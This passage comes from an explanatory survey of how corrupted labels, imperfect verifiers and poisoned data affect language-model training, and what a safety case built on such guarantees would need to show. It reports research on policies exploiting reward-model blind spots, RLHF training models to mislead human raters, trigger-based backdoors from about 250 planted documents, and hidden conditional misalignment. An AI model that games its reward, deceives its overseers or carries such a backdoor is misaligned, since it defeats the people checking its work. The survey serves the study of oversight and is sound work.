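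### Does relabelling repair the damage?

So far the developer has trained a reward model once and then optimised against it. She could also collect new labels as the policy changes, but researchers disagree about how much this solves.

The research nonprofit FAR AI made the pessimistic case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for training a powerful AI system rely on a second model to score or check its work. If the second model has weaknesses, the system can get a high score by exploiting them, so training rewards it for doing so. FAR AI expected such weaknesses to persist even in very capable models. Its evidence included a 2022 experiment with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. An opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power learned to exploit its blind spots and won 97% of games. FAR AI rated the risk of exploitation as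 high for training against a reward model, and low to medium for imitating demonstrations, where a model gains little by fooling a judge.

Critics reply that raters will correct the exploits if they keep judging the policy's latest outputs. As soon as the policy starts to exploit a mistake, the raters see the resulting answers and mark them as bad. The developer retrains the reward model on these labels, and it stops rewarding the exploit. The reward model only has to be right about answers close to those the policy currently writes. On this view, the main drawback of a fragile reward model is that the developer needs more labels.

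The density-ratio bound supports part of this reply. Suppose the developer lets the policy at most double the probability of any output before she collects new labels. After ten rounds, some outputs may be 1,024 times as likely as at the start. If she uses the new labels each time to bring the reward model's error on current outputs back down to 3%, the reward model misjudges at most 6% of the policy's outputs in any round. With only the original labels, the bound would be 1,024 × 3%, which is over 100% and so guarantees nothing.

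The number of extra labels needed is also disputed. If correcting one exploit also teaches the reward model about similar ones, a few rounds of correction may be enough. If raters have to see almost every exploit separately, the number of labels could grow exponentially with task difficulty. FAR AI acknowledges that human correction helps, but warns that the system may find new exploits faster than people can label them. Critics expect larger models to learn from fewer labels, as they have so far. They also point out that developers usually penalise the policy for straying far from the original model, which slows exploitation.

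A policy may also keep behaviour it learned while the reward model still rewarded an exploit. The developer can reduce this risk by returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction and retraining it with the improved reward model. The process then requires more training as well as more labels.

All of this depends on what the new labels are like. The optimistic view assumes that the corruption rate stays low as the policy changes, so that new labels expose the mistakes that optimisation makes more common. When 2% of answers contain fabricated citations, a 3% corruption budget can cover all of their labels. If optimisation raises that share to 63%, the same budget covers only about one in 20, and honest labels far outnumber corrupted ones.

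On the pessimistic view, label errors can become more common as the policy uses an exploit more often. Suppose a fabricated citation fools raters 70% of the time. If 2% of answers contain one, this corrupts 1.4% of all labels, well within the 3% that the developer planned for. If 63% of answers contain one, it corrupts 44% of labels, and if every answer does, it corrupts 70%. Most of the new labels for these answers are wrong, so retraining strengthens the mistake, and collecting more labels of the same kind cannot correct it.

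Critics accept that relabelling requires raters whom the policy can't fool, but treat this as a separate problem. Developers hope to solve it by giving raters AI assistants that help them check difficult answers. FAR AI worries that the assistant is another model with weaknesses, and that the policy may learn to write answers that mislead both the assistant and the rater.

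## What happens when a minority of a language model's training data is corrupted?

The general bounds are too loose to predict how a few thousand bad labels will affect a network with billions of parameters, so researchers have corrupted a known share of a language model's training data and compared the resulting model with one trained on the original data. The same share of corrupted data can do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on which examples are wrong.

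### Randomly swapped preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. Before training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, chosen at random. The reward models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion. Wu then tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs, measuring how often they scored the preferred answer higher (pairwise accuracy) and by how much on average (the margin).

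The margin halved at a corruption rate of about 16% in DeBERTa and 33% in Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, was still above 61% at 30% corruption, and fell to chance only at 50%.

The usual formula for preferences explains most of this. If answer A scores 2 points above answer B, raters pick A 88% of the time. If 16% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 76% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points. If 30% are swapped, A wins 65% of the time and the gap is 0.6. The gap shrinks but keeps its sign until half the labels are wrong, and accuracy depends only on the sign. By this calculation, a 2-point gap shrinks by half when about 20% of the labels are swapped, and a very small gap does so at 25%, so Gemma held up better than a model that fit the swapped labels perfectly would have.

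A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss much of the corruption. Her test labels may also be unreliable. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, so even Wu's 0% condition contained many wrong labels.

Wu also swapped 30% of the pairs selectively. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa then disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% after random swaps at the same rate.

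Corruption also made the reward models worse at choosing answers. Wu had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each corrupted reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the unswapped data then scored the picks. Their advantage over a random answer shrank as corruption rose and vanished at 50%. Even so, every corrupted model scored its own picks higher when it had more answers to choose from.

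Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO scores an answer by how much training has raised its log probability, and pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two similar methods on sets of statements that express or reject a particular attitude. They randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels.

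The model's accuracy after training on flipped labels depended on how differently it represented the two kinds of statement internally. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the average representations were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy held steady up to a fairly high flip rate. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were only 5.1 units apart, and accuracy began to fall at a low flip rate. Im and Li prove for a simplified model that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, as in Angluin and Laird's analysis, and that more are needed when the two groups are close together. They expect more harm if an adversary chooses which labels to flip, but give no bound for that case.

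### Losses that correct for wrong labels

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the loss. Let L be the DPO loss for a comparison as recorded and L′ the loss with its label reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss, known as robust DPO, as

((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε).

When ε is 10%, this is 1.125L − 0.125L′. The recorded label is right nine times in ten. If we average the corrected loss over right and wrong labels at that rate, the terms for the wrong label cancel and exactly the clean loss remains.

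This works only on average, and only if the flips are random and the developer knows their rate. It also treats every comparison alike, whereas newer methods try to work out which comparisons are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a loss in which the flip probability varies by comparison. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each comparison a weight from 0 (reverse the label) to 1 (trust it), with 0.5 meaning that the comparison is ignored. They first train with ordinary DPO, then lower the weights of comparisons whose labels strongly conflict with the trained model's preferences, and repeat.

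In one experiment, a language model was fine-tuned with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, using either ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) or a reweighted version of it. Ordinary DPO did steadily worse as the share of flipped labels rose. The reweighted version's win rate did not fall, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels.

But one grade per comparison gives limited information about whether the label was flipped. Luo and colleagues show that when a comparison is as likely to be flipped as not, even a developer who knows that the true gap is 2 will be wrong 12% of the time about whether it was flipped. Their proof that the method finds the clearer flips also assumes that the first round of training already points in the right direction. An adversary might prevent this by concentrating the errors.

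In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), robust losses tended to do worse than the alternatives at low noise and caught up as noise increased. Few experiments use errors with a pattern, but *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to the length of the answers, creating a bias towards short ones. Its method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile, beat other robust losses on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model under both random and length-based flips.

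### Rewards from an imperfect verifier

In mathematics and programming, a program can often supply the reward by comparing an answer with a reference answer or running tests on code. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question from the model being trained and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

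*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the verifier makes random mistakes. In its simplified model, whether the policy improves or gets worse depends on the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the difference is positive and the policy eventually learns to answer correctly, though more slowly. If the two figures are reversed, the policy learns to answer wrongly. In experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks, the policy also switched from improving to getting worse as the difference fell below zero.

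El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, conclude that the policy's final accuracy is also lower. They include the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which Rad and colleagues' basic analysis leaves out. When the reward signal is weaker, this penalty stops the policy's improvement earlier.

Moderate random errors did little harm in practice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In randomly chosen cases, they reversed all the test results for the whole group of answers to a problem. Without errors, the average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of this at error rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these small differences. At a 20% error rate, the 95%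 interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

When all the results for a group are reversed, the training step points in exactly the opposite direction. At a 10% error rate, there are nine correct steps for each reversed one, so 80% of the signal remains on average. Flipping individual test results at the same rate did more harm, with a final score of 0.852 compared with 0.883 when whole groups were reversed, although this comparison is based on few training runs.

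Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy returned to a problem, so a problem marked wrongly once was usually marked correctly the next time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers, which stay wrong each time the policy returns to the problem. They rechecked the data from earlier experiments and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Those experiments had suggested that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers as from correct ones.

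They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures with different shares of wrong reference answers. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean training when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all were. They also studied 600 real training examples that pair a question with a database query, and found errors in a majority of them (62%). Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones.

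These two kinds of error also explain why researchers disagree about corrections. El Mansouri and colleagues adjust the reward using the verifier's error rates. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems with a verifier that randomly accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones. The correction raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.3%. Training without verifier errors gave 74.3%. The correction also helped with real reward models, whose error rates they estimated from a fifth of the data, with the largest gain for Llama-3.2-1B, from 52.5% to 59.2%.

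Zhu and Kang tried a correction of this type and four other improved algorithms with 50% of the reference answers wrong. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below training on clean data, even though Zhu and Kang gave the correction the true error rates.

A likely reason is that, in the variant of GRPO that El Mansouri and colleagues mostly use, their correction only multiplies the learning signal by a constant, which is 1/(1 − 0.3 − 0.4), or about 3.3, in the example. This variant subtracts the group's average reward, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. The multiplication makes up for a signal that random errors have weakened, but it gives the policy no information about which reference answers are wrong.

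Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a fixed verifier that reliably accepts certain wrong answers. They work out when the reward rises while correctness falls, and show that a developer generally can't detect the accepted errors without information beyond what she observes during training. In their experiments, which included a language model, independently checking only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

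### A few hundred planted documents

In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor by corrupting the comparisons used to train a reward model. In 2024, Tingchen Fu and colleagues built a benchmark of attacks on preference training. Such studies often reported the share of data the attacker controlled but did not test how the attacks' success changed with the mix of clean and poisoned data.

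*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models had proportionally more training text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the result held as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

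The fraction of poisoned data matters when clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. An adversary who targets one coin has to outweigh the honest tosses of that coin, and a larger dataset contains more of them. But no clean document contains the trigger, so adding clean documents adds no evidence against the poisoned ones. The corruption rate among documents with the trigger is 100% however large the dataset is, and the attacker only needs enough of these documents for the model to learn the pattern.

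This result is consistent with the bounds on average error, because the trigger almost never appears in the clean distribution. It shows that the number of poisoned examples a model tolerates need not grow with the dataset, as the conjecture about targeted poisoning would suggest. But that conjecture concerned cases that also occur in clean data, and the experiment does not settle what happens in those cases.

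When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, survive realistic safety training. They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones may take more corrupted examples to instil.

### Bad examples that affect unrelated behaviour

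In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The bounds on average error do not apply here because these questions come from outside the training distribution.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Broad misbehaviour appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. A pattern of internal activity linked to the misbehaviour was already present at 5%, when behavioural tests still detected no problem. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on correct health advice for just 35 steps reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.5%.

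A test may also miss misbehaviour because its prompts lack the context that triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, and found that misbehaviour could remain hidden until a prompt supplied a particular context. Misbehaviour increased on average with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined, and on others it appeared abruptly.

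The share of corrupted examples is a crude measure of their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some examples of bad advice contribute much more to emergent misalignment than others, and that methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data can identify the most influential ones. Low rates of misbehaviour are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences. By the usual criteria, 5.9% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. If 5% of a model's answers are misaligned after training on bad advice, they therefore cannot all be attributed to the bad advice.

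### When students copy their supervisor's errors

Developers may one day have to train models more capable than whoever grades them. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this situation by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation. With a training method that reinforced its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance.

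Such success is not guaranteed, because a student that can represent the pattern in its supervisor's errors fits the labels better by copying them.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a hard version of this problem. They replaced the correct answers to a share of problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, then trained it by reinforcement learning. In most settings, performance held up with 30% of the labels wrong. For Qwen models, it held up with as many as 70% wrong on mathematics and science, which featured heavily in their pretraining. Performance fell at 50% for Qwen on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data, and for Llama on mathematics.

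Llama's reward during training rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising the labels. Its written reasoning often did not support its final answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned much better from noisy labels when Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned it on worked-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not help.

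Zhu and Kang's wrong answers also came from the model they trained, and they call the result a "confirmation bias loop". When all the reference answers were wrong, the model received 149% more reward on average than with correct ones, because it already tended to write those wrong answers. It also explored fewer alternatives. Neither study used a separate, weaker supervisor to provide the labels, so both show more directly how a student reinforces its own errors than how it copies someone else's.

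The table sets these results beside what the theory led one to expect.

| Corruption | What theory led one to expect | What experiments found | Did a theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random preference swaps | Weaker signal, but the correct order survives below 50% | Margin halved at 16% or 33%, while accuracy barely changed at 10% | To random flips in general, but not to full training of large networks |
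| Swaps on the closest pairs | Possibly much worse than random swaps | Swapping 30% nearly destroyed the reward signal | Only as a worst-case limit |
| Fresh random verifier errors | Learning continues if right answers pass more often than wrong ones | Losses of about 2 points or less up to 30%, and a clear drop at 40% | Yes, in a simplified model of training |
| Fixed wrong reference answers | Repetition does not average the errors out | Accuracy fell by 1.5% at 10% corruption, and corrections did not help at 50% | No; the corrections assume random errors |
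| Planted documents with a trigger | Average error says nothing about inputs absent from clean data | About 250 documents were enough from 600 million to 13 billion parameters | None that predicts the number |
| Bad examples in one subject | No prediction for other subjects | Broad misbehaviour appeared at between 25% and 75% bad data | No |
| Wrong labels that match the student's own errors | The student may copy any pattern it can represent | Some models coped with 70%, and others degraded at 50% | No |

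## Do the mistakes of human and AI overseers behave like a small corrupted fraction?

In most of these experiments, researchers chose which labels to corrupt, so they knew ε. A developer who wants to apply the theorems to her own raters has to assume that their mistakes are a small minority, that she can treat the other labels as clean, and that she knows roughly how large ε is.

### How often people misjudge AI answers

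Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually right. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, they chose correctly 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without any research.

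Participants' own research even raised their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as confirmation. GPT-4 also suggested research, but for the questions it had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, such mistakes were more common on questions that the AI had got wrong. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly one of the four wrongly beforehand. Their final answers were wrong on 29% of all questions, but on 62.5% of those that the model had got wrong. They answered the other 72 of those questions correctly, but some of these successes were luck, because in 20 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Participants who first read AI-written arguments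 for both options did better on the questions that the model had got wrong, though not significantly better overall.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying, and took the most common answer of three raters. Some raters worked alone. Others saw an AI model's three best answers in random order, or reviewed a version of the task that a model had split into parts and mostly filled in.

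| Overseers | Wrong overall | Wrong where the AI was right | Wrong where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals talking to GPT-3.5 (Recchia and colleagues) | 29% | 18% | 63% |
| Panels of three without help (Shi and colleagues) | 38% | 24% | 63% |
| Panels shown an AI's three best answers | 38% | 16% | 79% |
| Panels reviewing an AI's partly completed task | 36% | 11% | 78% |

These error rates are far higher than a developer should expect from ordinary grading, because Shi and colleagues picked datasets on which AI models scored below 70%. They also did not assign the kinds of help at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. Still, the overall error rate stayed almost the same while the panels caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

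A low ε can hide the same problem. Suppose 400 of the developer's 10,000 answers are bad. Raters accept 250 of them, or 62.5%, and wrongly reject 50 of the 9,600 good answers. That makes 300 wrong grades, so ε is 3%. The correct rule disagrees with all 300, but a rule that accepts everything disagrees only with the 200 recorded rejections. The minimum-disagreement learner therefore selects the rule that accepts everything. That rule's error is 4%, within the guaranteed 6%, even though it accepts all 400 bad answers.

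Better models make this harder to notice. If the next model writes only 100 bad answers in 10,000 and raters still accept 62.5% of them, these mistakes make up 0.6% of the grades. So ε falls even though the raters are no better at spotting bad answers.

### Can assistance help people find more errors?

Whether an AI fact-checker's mistakes make human raters less accurate can depend on what the raters are shown. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked sentences written by the company's Gemini model, with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, seeing its verdicts and reasoning made raters more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was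 right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). But when the same pool of raters had had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Without such help, even experts can miss many flaws. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in a paper. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted.

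AI reviewers can do considerably better on planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate when a developer pools many reviewers' output.

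### Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

Training a model may also raise its raters' error rates. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on story answers, with a reward model built for that task, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs.

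No theorem about a corrupted minority would apply to labels with an error rate above 50%. But the experiment had serious flaws, which Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model received none of the story. Fluri and his colleagues reran one of the three setups with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness.

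They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. The original result may still be a fair warning about tasks that a model cannot do, where it can gain approval only by sounding right, but it is poor evidence about tasks that the model can learn.

Raters also do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only a modest overall preference for answers that agree with the user. Raters often favoured answers that validated the user in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but often marked them down in Community Alignment. A developer therefore cannot infer the direction of her raters' bias from data produced by other raters.

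### Do overseers make the same mistakes?

If corruption is counted grade by grade, the grades outside the corrupted fraction are clean by definition. But a method that sorts raters into bad and honest ones assumes that the honest raters are right, or at least that their mistakes are independent.

Human raters often make mistakes on the same items. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and each sentence had about 5.5 ratings. If five such raters made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual majority was right 80.6% of the time.

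For AI judges, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap with a standard formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With r = 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. However many such judges a developer adds, the total cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

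The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items, while a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would be unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. By the same formula, ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones.

The errors of more accurate judges can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, while a majority vote of three independent judges with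 92% accuracy would be right 98% of the time. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

Adding more judges may not help. Suppose each judge independently has a 70% chance of being fooled by any fabricated citation. A single judge lets through 70% of fabricated citations, a majority vote of 11 judges lets through 92%, and a majority vote of 101 lets through practically all of them. Voting averages out the judges' random variation but not the bias they share, so it reduces errors on answers that most judges get right and increases them on the rest.

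Another risk is that an AI judge shares errors with the model it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. So a developer who grades one version of a model with another gets the most lenient grades on the errors that both versions make.

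Adding a different kind of judge can help more than adding another copy of the same one. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models. A perfect rule for choosing between the human panel and the AI would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the AI alone, but the practical rules the researchers tried gained nothing on average. Jain and colleagues had more success because their AI fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. They accepted its verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had seen the evidence. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%.

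### Does optimisation leave the mistakes that reviewers miss?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such overlap becomes dangerous when AI agents do the research meant to show that the next generation of AI is safe, even if the agents sabotage nothing. Their argument starts from research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. If developers train agents on people's approval of such work, training removes only the mistakes that people notice.

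Selection alone can produce this effect. Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 900 are obvious and 100 are subtle. Reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 865 mistakes (86.5%) in total. If training eliminates exactly those 865, 45 obvious and 90 subtle mistakes remain, and the same reviewers would catch only 38% of them. A developer who relied on a catch rate measured on ordinary or planted errors would then greatly overestimate how many of the remaining mistakes reviewers catch.

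Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect hidden errors. Agents may make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Because agents share weights and training data, ten of their papers that seem to support the same conclusion may all depend on one mistaken assumption. Human researchers also share blind spots, but in most fields later experiments expose them, whereas a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

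The adversarial model already allows for correlated mistakes. A nasty adversary may coordinate all its changes, so a guarantee against it holds even if every bad grade has the same cause. On this view, correlation matters in only two ways.

Correlated errors can make ε larger than the developer thinks. She may expect a majority of three judges to be wrong 2% of the time when it is wrong 7% of the time. Correlation also invalidates methods that assume independent errors, including majority votes, losses that correct for random flips, many algorithms for unreliable raters, and ordinary significance tests. Hossain and colleagues used ten judges to compare two sets of answers on 100 pairs at a time. In up to 28% of these comparisons, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference, but a test that counted the 100 pairs did not.

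This reply does not refute the argument about optimisation, because the guarantee assumes a fixed ε, and ε rises if training shifts the model towards answers that fool its reviewers.

### How many checks does it take to bound ε?

A developer can estimate ε by checking a random sample of grades against answers she knows to be correct. If a share ε of all grades are wrong, the chance that n independent checks find no mistake is (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so if 300 checks turn up no errors, she can say with 95% confidence that ε is at most about 1%. In general, the limit after n checks without an error is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 5%, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such checks.

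Every error she finds raises the limit.

| Bad grades found | 95% upper limit on ε after 300 checks | After 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 9 | 5.2% | 0.52% |

At the 3% rate of the running example, she would find about nine bad grades in 300 checks, so she could rule out only rates above 5.2%. She would need many more checks if she plans to optimise against the reward model. The bound on mistakes under the new policy is 2Cε, where C is the density ratio. If C = 10, keeping the bound at or below 1% requires an ε of at most 0.05%, and showing that takes about 6,000 checks without a single error.

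All of this requires correct answers to check against. If the auditor notices only 44% of bad grades, like the experts in *EduPanel*, then finding no errors in 300 checks limits ε only to about 2.3%. For a kind of mistake the auditor never notices, no number of checks is enough. This is a particular danger if the auditor has the same blind spots as the raters, or if training has already removed the mistakes that people notice.

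Auditors also raise false alarms. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of the correct ratings, and at that rate auditors would report about 30 errors in 300 correct grades. Wrong reference answers can also make correct grades look like errors. Shi and colleagues required their reference answers to be at least 90% accurate, which may be good enough for comparing people with models. But in an audit, a 10% error rate in the reference answers would make a flawless set of accept-or-reject grades look 10% corrupted.

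A second audit helps find such errors only where it disagrees with the first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes how a person and an AI agent separately checked 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86% of them. A third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides. Any mistake they shared would have gone undetected among the claims they agreed on. Treating a unanimous AI panel as the reference has the same weakness, since 9.1% of Kohli's unanimous verdicts were wrong.

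The developer must also draw the sample from the answers she cares about. If 3% of answers concern security, 300 random checks will include about nine of them. Finding no errors among those nine shows only that the corruption rate for security answers is probably below 28%. To lower that limit to 1%, she needs to check 300 security answers and find no errors. She should also choose the items only after the raters have finished.

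An audit can also go out of date as the policy changes. Even if raters treat each answer as before, a density ratio of 10 between the new and old policies raises a 1% limit on the error rate to 10%. A fresh audit of 300 answers from the new policy would restore the 1% limit, provided the auditor can still recognise the mistakes.

### What is a clean label when people disagree?

The corruption rate is undefined until the developer decides which standard the grades should follow. A rater can use a library catalogue to determine whether a citation is fabricated, but competent raters may disagree about the tone of a condolence letter without any of them making a mistake.

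One solution is to define the clean label as the majority view of some population. Kohli did this with a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each item. If 60 of 100 people find an answer acceptable, its clean label is "acceptable", and a rater picked at random from the same population will disagree with that label 40% of the time. The developer would measure a 40% corruption rate for such answers, even though every rater honestly reported their own view.

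Such disagreement is much less harmful than an adversary who can corrupt the same fraction of labels. It is Massart noise, so a learner with enough data and computing time can recover the majority view. But the majority view means less the closer the split is to even. If 51 people accept an answer and 49 reject it, bribing two of the 51 reverses the majority, and with it the label that counts as clean.

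She could instead train the model to predict what share of people would accept each answer. A randomly chosen rater's grade is then a fair sample of the target, even if most raters disagree with it, and only grades that misreport the rater's view count as corrupted. This keeps more information about the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide whether a model should give an answer that 60% of people accept. The choice of population matters too, since doctors and patients may accept the same medical advice at different rates.

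A written standard or an expert panel can settle what counts as a clean label, but the standard or the panel may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. If the leading physicists of 1880 had audited physics papers, they would have found few errors on this point. If experts share a mistake, 300 checks against their judgement put an upper bound on how often the grades differ from expert opinion, but the grades could be wrong much more often than that.

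To study such cases, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks where someone knows the answer, such as questions that experts can judge but laypeople cannot, or research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ended. A developer could measure ε on these tasks, but would then have to assume that the overseers' error rate is similar on questions nobody has answered yet.

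## What would a safety claim based on these guarantees have to show?

A developer can use a theorem about corrupted labels in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with stated assumptions and evidence, that a model is safe. But she also has to show that the theorem's assumptions hold for her raters, her training run and the work she gives the model.

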